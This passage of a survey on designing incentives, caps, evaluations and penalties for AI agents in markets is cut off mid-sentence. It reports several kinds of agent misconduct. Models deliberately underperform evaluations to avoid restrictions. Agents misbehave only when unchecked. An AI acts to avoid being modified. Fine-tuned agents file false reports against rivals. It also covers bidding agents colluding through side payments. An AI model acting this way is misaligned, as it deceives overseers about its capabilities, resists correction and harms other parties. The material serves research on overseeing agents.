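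In the group orders, agents often completed a purchase before reading messages from the others. Letting only a leader check out made almost no difference. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without changes. The platform could therefore fix much of this problem without changing anyone's payoff.

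Separate agents can also fail because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Gemini agents completed 5.5 on average when all nine saw the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. The overall share of requests for each option barely changed, but the agents within a group spread their requests better. The different numbers probably helped otherwise identical agents make different choices, much as private recommendations do. The numbers made no difference to Haiku agents, which chose the same option in every condition.

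A coordinator avoids many of these problems, but it needs to know what each user wants. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing scenarios, users explained why their jobs mattered by citing deadlines and consequences, and the coordinator could trust what they said. If real users learned that it ranked jobs by these explanations, they would have a reason to exaggerate, and the operator might need a payment rule such as VCG to keep them honest.

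## Steering learning agents with payments and adaptive rules

A designer who can't replace the owners' agents with a single coordinator may still be able to pay them to behave differently while they learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, first presented in 2024, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study a mediator that watches no-regret learners play the same game many times. The mediator can add payments that depend on what the players do, but it can't fine them or change the game. The steering problem, as they call it, is to make both the share of rounds in which players depart from a chosen equilibrium and the average payment per round shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

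### Paying learners to leave a bad equilibrium

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can hunt hares alone. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B stag | B hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The hunters are in equilibrium when both hunt the stag and also when both hunt hares. Hunting the stag is better only if the other hunter does so more than half the time. Learners that start by mostly hunting hares will therefore tend to keep doing so and earn 1 each instead of 4.

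Suppose the mediator pays 1 to a hunter who hunts the stag while the other hunts hares, plus 0.1 to any hunter who hunts the stag. If the other hunter hunts the stag, a hunter now gets 4.1 from hunting the stag and 3 from hunting hares. If the other hunts hares, the payoffs are 1.1 and 1. Hunting the stag is better by at least 0.1 in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy.

The payment of 1 compensates a hunter when the other fails to cooperate. Like the promised payments that select an equilibrium in the deployment game, it costs nothing once both players cooperate. Learning agents need slightly more than 1, because with exactly 1 both actions would earn 1 against a hare hunter, and two agents could keep hunting hares without regret. The extra 0.1 makes hunting stag the better choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small bonus plus compensation equal to the full range of the game's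 payoffs can steer learners to any equilibrium of a one-shot game, provided no player randomises in that equilibrium.

### What steering costs

A fixed total budget is not enough if play goes on for too long. Suppose the mediator can spend only 100. Two learners could hunt hares in every round except when the mediator offers one of them enough to make hunting the stag alone worthwhile. That hunter takes the offer, which costs the mediator more than 1, and both return to hares in the next round. After at most 100 such rounds the money runs out, and both hunt hares from then on. They may regret some of those rounds, but 100 rounds barely change an average over millions, so they still count as no-regret learners.

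If the budget can grow, the mediator has to choose the size of the bonus. Call the bonus $\alpha$ and the agents' regret per round $r$. Each departure from the target costs an agent at least $\alpha$, so an agent can depart in at most a fraction $r/\alpha$ of rounds. Ignoring constants, the average payment is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{r}{\alpha},$$

where the first term is the bonus and the second is the compensation paid when somebody departs. A smaller bonus saves money at first but lets the agents wander for longer. The best choice is about $\sqrt{r}$. Standard no-regret algorithms have an $r$ of about $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ rounds, so both the average payment and the share of departures shrink at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$.

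Over 10,000 rounds, that is an average payment of about 0.1 per round and a total of 1,000. Over 100 million rounds, the average falls to about 0.01 but the total rises to 1 million, so "vanishing" payments can still be expensive.

The guarantee covers any agent with low regret, whatever its algorithm. It doesn't cover the Q-learners that cooperated through spontaneous coupling, because each of them would have earned more by always defecting against the same opponent moves.

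The target also has to be an equilibrium. At the price-comparison server, heavy traffic always brings an owner 2 more than moderate traffic, so a mediator that could only pay would have to keep paying each owner more than 2 every round to hold both at moderate use. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) asked whether information could reduce this cost. In their investment game, only the mediator knows whether conditions are good or bad, and it sends the players public signals about them. They show that for some targets, even signals combined with vanishing payments are not enough, so the mediator has to keep paying. Choosing what to disclose before play begins can speed up learning, but only by a constant factor.

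If players randomise in the target equilibrium, the mediator needs to give advice as well as payments. Zhang and colleagues show that vanishing payments alone can fail then, because the players may keep settling on an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If the mediator gives each player a private recommendation, it can reward players for following it. It could use this method to teach learners the scheme for the shared data feed, in which each owner knew only its own recommendation.

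### When the mediator sees only the moves played

In a one-shot game, a player's move is its whole strategy. In a game with several stages, a strategy also includes what the player would do in situations that never arise, so a mediator that sees only what happened can't reward that part of the strategy.

Zhang and colleagues show why this matters with a version of the stag hunt for many players. Suppose there are ten hunters. In 10 out of 11 rounds, one randomly chosen hunter gets ½ for choosing the hare and nothing for choosing the stag. In the other round, all ten decide in turn, starting with a random hunter. If all choose the stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one chooses the hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything. Hunters can't tell which kind of round they are in. They do best overall if everyone always chooses the stag, but everyone choosing the hare is also an equilibrium.

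To get the hunters to stop choosing the hare, the mediator could pay lone hunters for choosing the stag. But lone hunts would still occur after everyone had switched, so these payments would never shrink. The mediator can otherwise reward a hunter for switching only when that hunter goes first in a group hunt and the next one chooses the hare. This happens to a given hunter at most once in 110 rounds, so the payment has to be more than 5 to outweigh the hare's appeal. With 100 hunters, it would have to be more than 50. For any fixed cap on single payments, a game with enough hunters would require a payment above the cap.

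Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, $T$. The average payment then falls only as $T^{-1/8}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds instead of 10,000 times. These are worst-case rates, but a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough in most of the games Zhang and colleagues simulated.

### Designers that learn

A mediator using these rules has to know the game, including the players' payoffs. In the earlier *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had the designer learn too, training a planning agent to reward and punish two simple learners. Ordinary trial and error works poorly here because a reward affects welfare only through the learners' later behavior. The planner therefore predicted how each learner would adjust after the next round and changed its rewards so that the adjustment would raise total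 welfare.

The table shows how likely both learners were to cooperate after 4,000 rounds, and after another 4,000 with the planner switched off.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never a planner** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| **With the planner** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **After switching it off** | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because it is an equilibrium there, so neither learner could gain by defecting alone. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The result for Chicken averages runs that ended very differently.

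The planner could still maintain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at little cost because it could punish defection. It first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection had become rare. The amounts it handed out fell towards zero, just as nobody pays the server's charge for heavy use once it is in place. A mediator that cannot impose fines must keep paying agents to maintain cooperation.

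In the main experiment, the planner could calculate the effect of its rewards exactly. When it had to estimate the effect from observed play, cooperation reached only 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, looked more than one adjustment ahead. In the inner loop of their method, participants learn while the designer's policy stays fixed. In the outer loop, the designer changes its policy according to how well it did over that whole learning period, then faces new participants. One version of the method calculates how the policy affects learning, while the other only tries small random changes to the policy and favours those that do well.

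They first tested it in 12 two-player games in which the designer was also a player, maximising its own payoff. The method matched the best of several well-known strategies in every game except the prisoner's dilemma, where it beat them all. A seller could therefore use it to exploit learning customers.

In the other test, the designer's goal was the participants' total welfare. Four people with unequal funds chose how much to pay into a pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and the designer decided how to divide it. The learned rule produced higher welfare than equal shares, random shares or two kinds of proportional shares, both with artificial learners and with 236 groups of people. Dividing the pool in proportion to what each person paid in already makes contributing worthwhile, because each unit returns 1.6 to its giver. The learned rule probably did better than this by raising contributions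 faster within the game's ten rounds. Dropouts make the human result less certain. When someone left, the researchers substituted random choices, and they later excluded these from the analysis, which removed 39% of the responses. However, the remaining players had still been reacting to random partners.

### Learning what agents want by paying them

Research since 2025 has added proofs for cases where the designer does not initially know the agents' payoffs. A learning agent responds to its whole history, so it may keep choosing action A long after a payment has made action B better. Raising the payment for B until the agent switches can therefore be an unreliable way to discover how much it prefers A to B.

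In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the designer instead lowers the payment for an action whenever the agent chooses it and raises the payments for the others. Suppose A is worth 0.7 to the agent and B is worth 0.3, and the designer starts by paying 1 for either. The agent favours A, so the payment for A falls and the payment for B rises. They balance at averages of 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, where each action brings the agent a total of 1.5. The difference of 0.4 between the average payments is how much more the agent values A than B.

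Ten times the precision takes 100 times as many rounds. With several agents, the designer studies one at a time and pays the others well to stick to particular actions. It has to repeat this for every combination of the others' actions, so the work grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions, and every method needs a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to the number of combinations.

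By paying agents, the designer learns only how each agent compares its own actions, because nothing else affects the agent's behaviour. This is enough to steer the agents, but not always enough to decide which outcome to steer them toward. At the server, the operator could learn that A gains 2 from sending heavy traffic, and so that any charge above 2 deters heavy use. The operator wouldn't learn that 5 is the right charge, because A loses 5 when B sends heavy traffic whatever A does, so the loss doesn't affect A's behaviour.

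A designer with its own goal doesn't have this problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that such a designer can first learn the agents' preferences and then steer them. Its average result after payments approaches the best it can guarantee against no-regret learners, with a shortfall that shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$. In this version the designer may keep paying forever if the outcome is worth it.

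Their method for several agents requires one-shot games. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) extended the approach to games with several stages, for a mediator that doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only the moves they actually make. This answered a question that the original steering paper had left open. Over $T$ rounds, departures from the target and the mediator's shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink at about $T^{-1/4}$, and average payments shrink at about $T^{-1/8}$. Learning about rare situations can take many more test rounds. If a decision comes up in one round out of ten, the bound on the number of test rounds is 100 times higher than if it came up every time. The procedure also works through every combination of the players' complete plans, so it suits small games. The experiments used a stag hunt and a simplified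 form of poker.

These methods for several agents assume that an agent has no regret for each signal the designer sends. An agent can achieve this by keeping a separate record for each signal, so it responds to a new signal as if it had no history. Owners don't have to build their agents this way, and an agent that carried experience from one signal to the next could give misleading answers.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) considers a designer and an agent that both learn while the agent's choices change the conditions they later face, as when an insurer offers a client discounts for safer behaviour. The designer again estimates the payments needed to steer the agent before using them. The average welfare loss shrinks to zero if the agent has low regret and explores enough.

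### When owners' agents pay one another

Owners can use payments too. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each owner sets a policy for how much its agent will pay other agents depending on what everyone does. The agents, all no-regret learners, then play many rounds under these policies.

When the price-comparison server has no charge, both agents send heavy traffic and each owner gets 3. Suppose A's agent pays B's agent 2.1 whenever B's agent sends moderate traffic. Moderate traffic is now B's dominant strategy, so B gets 1 + 2.1 = 3.1, and A, still sending heavy traffic, gets 8 − 2.1 = 5.9. B then has a reason to offer A's agent the same deal. If it does, both agents send moderate traffic, the payments cancel out, and each owner gets 6 without the operator's help.

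In the stag hunt, if both agents are hunting hares, either owner could take the mediator's place and pay the other's agent to risk going after the stag. The payments would shrink to almost nothing once both agents cooperated, and the paying owner's payoff would rise from 1 to nearly 4. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that whenever the outcome with the highest total welfare is an equilibrium that the agents have failed to reach, at least one owner gains by paying to bring it about. With two owners, neither is worse off in any equilibrium of the payment policies than without payments.

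That protection doesn't extend to third parties, such as the seller in an auction. Suppose two owners use agents to bid in a second-price auction for an item worth 10 to the first owner and 6 to the second. If both agents bid honestly, the first owner pays 6 and gains 4. Now suppose the first owner has its agent always bid 10, and pays the other agent 0.1 whenever that agent bids 0. The second agent can't profit from outbidding 10, so it bids 0 and takes the 0.1. The first owner gains 9.9, the second gains 0.1, and the seller gets nothing.

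The first owner keeps its own agent bidding 10 by making it pay the second owner's agent a large penalty for any other bid. The penalty also makes it too expensive for the second owner to pay the first agent to bid less. This produces an approximate equilibrium, in which neither owner can gain more than a very small amount by changing its policy.

In a first-price auction, the seller keeps some revenue. The first owner's best simple policy is to pay the second bidder 3, half of that bidder's value, whenever the second agent bids 0. Both agents then vary their bids between 0 and 3. On average, the first owner gains 4.9 instead of 4, the second gains 3 instead of nothing, and the seller gets about 1.2 instead of 6. The second bidder wins about 22% of the time, which lowers total welfare by nearly 9%, close to the largest loss this policy can cause. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that, for a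 common class of no-regret algorithms, every equilibrium with two bidders benefits both owners and lowers the seller's revenue.

Side payments can therefore make second-price auctions the worse format for the seller, because a bidder can discourage its rival with a high bid without raising the price it pays. Taking turns is easier in these auctions for the same reason.

The evidence is theoretical, apart from simulations in which learning agents bid much as predicted in first-price auctions. The model assumes that owners know one another's values and keep their payment policies fixed long enough for the agents to learn. Competition law also restricts payments between rival firms. But trading bots on blockchains already make payments that depend on the order in which their transactions go through, and Kolumbus and colleagues call this practice widespread and largely unregulated.

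### A designer who controls only one market

The auctioneer in these examples sees bids of 10 and 0 but not the payment of 0.1. The bids could be the same if the second bidder had no use for the item. A minimum price of 5 would bring the seller 5 instead of nothing, but the seller would have to set it without being able to tell from the bids that somebody else was willing to pay 6.

Paying the second agent to bid honestly wouldn't be cheap either. The first owner saves 6 whenever the second agent bids 0, so it would pay almost that much to prevent an honest bid. The seller would have to offer the agent more than the first owner does in every round, which could use up everything the seller gained from the higher price. The steering results imply that a bonus close to zero is enough, because honest bidding is an equilibrium, but they assume that nobody else is paying the agent.

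Side payments can also undermine a charge that would work well without them. Suppose A has an urgent job and gains 6 from heavy traffic at the server, while B loses 5. With a charge of 5, A still gains 1, so the job goes ahead, as it should. But B could pay A 2 to stay at moderate use. A would accept, since 2 is more than 1, and B would lose 2 instead of 5. The job would then not happen, although it was worth more than the harm it would cause. The charge already makes A pay for the harm to B, and B's offer makes A count the same harm again.

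If the designer could block all payments between agents, that would prevent this, but it would also rule out the kind of contract that worked so well in the CoopEval public goods game. To tell such a contract from a payment for a low bid, the designer would need to know what each payment was for, and the record may be on a platform the designer doesn't control.

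## Designing rules for agents with unknown aims and hidden capabilities

Steering works on agents that pursue a definite payoff and choose from actions the designer can list. But developers only partly understand how training shapes an agent's behaviour, so an agent's aims may differ slightly from its owner's. It may also be able to do things that nobody has seen it do. Both platforms and owners who set rules for their own agents can face these problems.

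In their September 2026 framework, Bergemann and colleagues adapt the standard theory to a designer who knows neither what the agent wants nor what it can do or find out. The agent also takes actions, in addition to reporting information. An auctioneer who has collected the bids can hand over the item, but an owner whose purchasing agent reports that stocks are low still depends on that agent to place a sensible order.

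### What an agent can hide

An agent's type in this framework has four parts: the actions it can take, its payoff from each action, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how much more it will learn before it acts. The agent first reports a type. The designer responds with a recommended plan and a reward for each action, where a reward of minus infinity bans the action. The agent then receives its information and acts.

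A report can be an evaluation score or a record from a trial period, since the designer can base permissions on either. An agent can hide a capability in a test but not fake one. For example, it can fail a test of hard programming problems on purpose, but it can't pass without being able to solve them. Tests don't stop an agent from faking its preferences, because a biased agent can claim to be unbiased.

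The revelation principle extends to agents that act as well as report. The designer need only consider mechanisms in which an agent does best by reporting honestly and then following the mechanism's recommendation. Such a mechanism must deter an agent from lying and then disobeying, which can benefit the agent even when lying or disobeying alone would not.

### Correcting a bias

Suppose an owner has an agent buy its stock. The right quantity, $\theta$, depends on demand, which only the agent can see. If the agent buys $a$ units, the owner's payoff is $-(a-\theta)^2$ and the agent's is

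$$-(a-\theta-b)^2.$$

Left alone, the agent buys $b$ units too many, so $b$ is its bias.

If the owner knows that $b = 1$, a charge of 2 per unit corrects the agent exactly. If the right quantity is 5, the agent's payoff with the charge is −12 from buying 6, −11 from 5 and −12 from 4, so it buys 5. The same charge works for any $\theta$, so the owner doesn't need to know demand. The charge need not be in money, as long as it reduces whatever the agent is trying to maximise.

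Now suppose $b$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A charge of 2 makes an unbiased agent buy one unit too few, while a biased agent buys one too many if there is no charge. A charge of 1 makes either agent's purchase wrong by half a unit. In general, a charge of $2\hat{b}$ makes an agent behave as if its bias were $b - \hat{b}$.

The owner could ask the agent to report its bias and charge 2 per unit only if it admits to a bias of 1. A biased agent would then deny it, so the owner adds a bonus for admitting it. If the right quantity averages 5, an agent that admits to the bias and buys correctly pays 10 on average, which a bonus of 10 offsets. The agent then gains nothing by lying about its bias if it still buys the right quantity, or by buying the wrong quantity if it reports its bias honestly.

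But a biased agent that claims to be unbiased and buys one unit too many gains 1. An unbiased agent that claims to be biased, collects the bonus and buys one unit too few also gains 1. No bonus can prevent both lies, because the agent that most needs the charge would also give up the most to avoid it. The bonus would have to be at most 9 to keep the unbiased agent honest and at least 11 to keep the biased one honest.

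If a weaker AI system can observe the agent's bias, the owner can use that system as a monitor and let it choose the reward schedule. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of schedules from which even a moderately biased monitor picks the right one.

### Permissions and evaluations

Many designers can't adjust an agent's rewards but can limit its actions, for example with a spending cap. Suppose the right action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent's bias is never negative. If the designer knows the bias, the best cap is $1 - b$. A tighter cap would too often stop the agent from taking a high action when one was needed, and a looser one would let it overshoot too often. If the designer doesn't know the bias, the best cap is

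$$1 - \sqrt{\text{average of } b^2},$$

provided that no agent's bias is larger than this cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that offering agents a menu of permissions would do no better, because the most biased agents would claim to be unbiased to get the loosest limits.

For example, if three-quarters of agents are unbiased and a quarter have a bias of 0.4, the average of $b^2$ is 0.04 and the best cap is 0.8. This cap lowers the designer's average loss from 0.04 to 0.024. If every agent had a bias of 0.2, the best cap would still be 0.8, but the loss would fall only to 0.029. A cap reduces the loss more when a few agents have a large bias than when all agents share a moderate one.

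Evaluations can improve on a single cap if capability and bias are related. Suppose weaker agents can take actions only up to 0.9, and stronger ones up to 1. If the weaker agents have a bias of 0.4 and the stronger ones are unbiased, the designer wants a cap of 0.6 for weaker agents and none for stronger ones. A stronger agent has no reason to underperform in the evaluation, since a low score would get it capped, and a weaker agent can't earn a high score. The designer therefore does as well as if it knew every agent's type.

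If the stronger agents are the biased ones, the designer would like to cap them at 0.6 and the weaker ones at 0.9. But a strong agent could then deliberately underperform in the evaluation to get the looser limit. To prevent this, the cap must not fall as scores rise, so the designer's best option is a cap of 0.8 for everyone, which makes the evaluation useless. If only agents of middling capability are badly biased, the designer can give them a common cap and relax it for those that show they are more capable.

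Which case applies to real systems is an empirical question. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that this can happen even if an agent doesn't understand the situation. If developers retrain the agents they catch misbehaving, those that misbehave only when nobody is checking will remain.

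These results also require the designer to know which actions agents might take and how likely each type of agent is. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a linear contract, such as a fixed share of output, can be best when the designer doesn't know what the agent can do. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that his result assumes none of the agent's available actions could severely harm the designer. This assumption is hard to make about an AI agent with unknown capabilities.

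### Rewards that depend on another agent

A second agent can help the designer correct a bias of unknown size. Suppose the designer wants two purchasing agents to each buy the right quantity, which both agents can see is 5. The designer knows that their biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which agent buys too much. With biases of 1 and −1, the agents would buy 6 and 4. If the designer deducts 4.5 times the squared difference between their purchases from each agent's reward, they buy 5.1 and 4.9. A larger multiplier brings them closer to 5.

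Penalising disagreement is not enough by itself. If both agents have a bias of 1, they both buy 6 and incur no penalty. With biases of 3 and −1, the same penalty leads them to buy 6.2 and 5.8, close to the right quantity plus their average bias. If the owner knew that the first agent's bias was always three times the second's and in the opposite direction, it could work out both biases from the gap between their purchases and include the right correction for each in the reward.

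Bergemann and colleagues prove that such coupled rewards can bring both agents as close as desired to the right action, provided the agents' biases lie on a known curve on which one falls as the other rises. How to couple rewards when the biases can vary independently is an open question. Two copies of one model will probably share a bias, so they are a poor choice for this scheme. Models from different developers may not have opposite biases either.

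### Scoring agents on each other's reports

If agents know different things, the designer can also score each agent's report against what the other agent reports. In a version of Bergemann and colleagues' example, two agents inspect each shipment. Half the shipments are sound, and neither agent then finds anything wrong. When a shipment is faulty, exactly one agent, chosen at random, spots the fault. The owner accepts a shipment only if both agents report that it is sound, and each agent privately gains 1 from every acceptance. The owner gives them these scores:

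| | Other reports "sound" | Other reports "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports "sound"** | 7 | 1 |
| **Agent reports "faulty"** | 9 | −9 |

An agent that found nothing wrong thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing. It expects a score of 5 from reporting "sound" and 3 from reporting "faulty". An agent that spotted a fault knows that the other did not. It gets 9 if it reports the fault and 8 if it lies, made up of a score of 7 and the 1 from acceptance.

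This works because what an agent has seen changes what it expects the other to report. The designer must know these expectations to set the scores. Such scores cannot separate two types that expect the same reports from others. Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but there are others. If one agent always reports "sound" and the other always reports "faulty", neither gains by changing, and the owner rejects every shipment.

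If the rewards are large enough, the designer can use such scores to implement any rule the agents can carry out. Bergemann and colleagues argue that rewards for AI agents can be free and unlimited, which makes sense if a reward is just a number used in training. They cite a 2026 study by Qiu, Carroll and Allen in which training with peer scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when fine-tuned to deceive.

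In a market, the rewards may be money. If each inspector gained 1,000 from an acceptance, the scores would have to be at least 500 times larger. At that scale, an honest agent that found nothing wrong would receive either 3,500 or 500, depending on what the other agent found, and few owners would accept that risk for a routine inspection.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) allows rewards to be costly and limited. If the largest possible charge on the purchasing agent were 1 per unit, an agent with a bias of 1 would still buy half a unit too many. Tian also proves that a standard peer score can't stop very small lies when types vary continuously. If an agent gains $h$ and loses $100h^2$ from a lie of size $h$, a lie of 0.001 gains it 0.001 and loses it only 0.0001. Scaling up the score makes the profitable lies smaller but never eliminates them,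 although a designer may be able to tolerate small ones.

### Future access as the reward

A designer with little money may still control which agents it deploys next. In one of Tian's examples, from the October 2026 revision, two agents compete for a single future place. Each chooses an effort $a$ that costs it $a^2/2$, and an agent's chance of getting the place is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu(\text{own effort} - \text{rival's effort}).$$

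If the place is worth $B$ and the agents multiply future payoffs by $\delta$, each chooses an effort of $\delta B\mu$, which is 0.45 when $B = 10$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.05$. The designer gets this effort without paying for it. The effort lowers each agent's payoff by about 0.10, and each still has an even chance of the place, so both would be better off if neither tried.

The same incentive can also make agents underperform on evaluations. Suppose the designer restricts capable agents, so each extra point on an evaluation reduces an agent's chance of deployment by 0.05. If underperforming by $x$ points costs the agent $x^2/2$, it scores 0.45 points below its true capability. If the designer uses the score only half the time, the shortfall is half as large. Using evaluation results more often can therefore make them less accurate.

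Competition for access depends on scarcity, because neither agent would have a reason to make an effort if the designer were going to deploy both anyway. The limited licences that prevented too many agents from entering the earlier marketplace could also reward good conduct, if the designer allocated some of them by past behaviour instead of auctioning them all. An agent may not care about being deployed again, but its owner or developer usually does, because they earn money from its work.

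### Whether AI agents have stable preferences

Charges and rewards can influence agents predictably only if the agents' choices are consistent enough. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. When the tasks were answering questions, more capable models were less likely to choose in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The models also had preferences that their developers had probably not intended. For instance, they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and many chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

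Some models, however, chose largely by position. They would have picked the option in a particular position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. When these models were excluded, the link between capability and consistency was weaker for questions, and there was no clear link for occupational tasks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options and found that some reversed their choice when the options swapped places, especially over horizons of one to five years. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), researchers varied an option step by step, and models' preferences followed an ordered trend in 77.2% of test blocks but strictly kept to the order only 59.5% of the time on average.

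Agents can also be inconsistent about what their owners want. If an agent estimates that you would pay up to 300 for one flight and 250 for another, it should also estimate that you would be indifferent between them if the first cost 50 more. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found large and persistent inconsistencies of this kind in six models' judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. Such an agent could misreport its owner's values to a strategy-proof auction without trying to gain anything.

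Even a stable preference may not provide an incentive. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that mentioning pay in a prompt had no consistent effect on models' accuracy, and argues that this is because a model always makes its maximum effort. That explanation is hard to reconcile with *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), in which telling models directly that good performance was important improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. But according to Wang and colleagues, the same study found that offering models outcomes they preferred had no reliable effect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the effects of incentives varied between models, although threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain for all but one of them.

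A charge of 2 per unit may therefore do nothing if it exists only in an agent's prompt. It is more likely to work if developers apply it during training, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, or if the owner has to pay it and can replace an agent that buys too much. Bergemann and colleagues require only that an agent's choices fit some payoff, which can depend on its instructions. The agent need not have desires in any deeper sense.

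Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare a training reward to a contract that can't cover every situation. An agent that earned high rewards in training may therefore still pursue something else in a new market. The paper also notes that an agent's preferences could change during a game. A reward applied in training may then change the agent's bias $b$, but the charge was calculated assuming that $b$ stays fixed.

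### Whether the designer keeps its word

The framework assumes that the designer commits to its rules before the agent reports. This assumption matters little in the two evaluation examples. When the stronger agents are unbiased, each agent gets the cap that the designer would choose for it anyway. When the stronger agents are the biased ones, they can all score as low as the weaker ones, and a designer that can't tell them apart again does best with a cap of 0.8.

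Commitment matters more when the designer has to reward past behaviour. After two agents have competed for a future place, the designer may prefer whichever is cheaper to run, because their effort is already spent. If owners expect this, they have no reason to make their agents try harder. An agent that admits to a bias faces a different risk, which is that the designer may retrain it instead of giving it the promised bonus. UK AISI lists this as an open problem, noting that a designer can modify an AI's preferences in response to what it does, and that an AI that knows this may act to avoid being modified.

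A designer that never changes its rules is stuck with its first estimate of agents' biases. On the economics site Knowledge Problem, Lynne Kiesling objects that the framework assumes the designer's beliefs are fixed and doesn't specify who may revise the rules when conditions change. She contrasts it with electricity markets in which devices submit bids and the price adjusts every few minutes. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills.

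The owner of the purchasing agent could adjust its charge in a similar way if the owner learned the right quantity after each order. If the agent had bought half a unit too many, the owner could raise the charge by 1 per unit. But an agent that looked ahead could buy less than it wanted for a while to keep the charge low, as the buyer in the earlier pricing example reported a low value to bring down later prices.

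## Reporting, reputation and penalties for breaking the rules

A spending cap or a charge changes an agent's behavior only if the designer can detect violations and penalize them. Most marketplaces can't check every action, so an agent may misdescribe its goods or fail to deliver them if it expects no penalty.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose that breaking a rule gains an agent $G$, the designer detects it with probability $p$, and the agent then loses $F$. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

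$$pF \geq G.$$

In an example from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a high-quality product costs 4 to make and sells for 8. A low-quality one costs 2, so a seller that passes it off as high quality earns 6 instead of 4. To deter this, the seller puts down a deposit of 8, which it loses if a buyer proves that the description was false. If buyers challenge a share $p$ of false listings, cheating earns $6 - 8p$ on average, which is less than 4 when $p$ is above a quarter. A challenge costs the buyer 1 and wins the deposit, so a cheated buyer has good reason to make one.

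The same reasoning applies to charges set to match a harm. If the operator of the price-comparison server detected only a quarter of heavy use, it would have to charge 20 instead of 5 for the average charge to equal the harm.

Checks can also penalise honest agents by mistake. Suppose a seller that cheats loses its deposit of 8 in 30% of sales, and an honest seller loses it in 5%. The cheating seller then loses an average of 2.4 per sale and the honest seller 0.4. The difference of 2 is just enough to cancel the gain from cheating. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the difference falls to 1.6 and cheating is again more profitable than honesty. A deposit of 10 would bring the difference back to 2, but honest sellers would lose an average of 1 per sale, a quarter of their profit.

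Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a firm, such as a lender, that checks some of the claims people make to it. They prove that when checks can wrongly flag honest people, welfare is highest with just enough enforcement to deter cheating. Further checks penalise more honest people without deterring anyone else.

A designer can reach that level with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones. In the first case above, a deposit of 80 and a tenth as many checks would deter sellers equally well. Honest sellers would still lose 0.4 per sale on average, but the loss would fall on one sale in 200 and wipe out the profit from 20 others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm prefers severe penalties and little checking if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, whereas a designer concerned with everyone's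 welfare prefers milder penalties and more checking.

Severe penalties can also weaken witness evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) shows that a milder sentence can deter more crime, partly because accusers face less risk of retaliation.

### Agents that report one another

A platform can run fewer checks if it lets agents report one another, but competitors may have their own reasons to accuse each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this kind of reporting in three simulated environments over 15 rounds. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished a shared lake whose stock could collapse. Each environment had rules, such as a ban on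 deceptive advertising. Half the agents were compliant. The rest were either models fine-tuned on unrelated bad advice and insecure code, or models prompted to win aggressively.

At first, any report removed its target for the rest of the run. The non-compliant agents filed false reports against competitors. When those non-compliant agents were the fine-tuned models, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones in the social media and chatbot environments. In the lake environment, the same models mostly reported real offenders. An advertiser can gain votes when any rival is removed, but a fisher gains most when the agent removed is one taking too many fish.

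Having a small language model check each report improved the results in all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, but false reporters still faced no penalty. A rule that removed false reporters penalized them, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker had wrongly rejected.

The most consistent design gives each agent a reliability score as a reporter:

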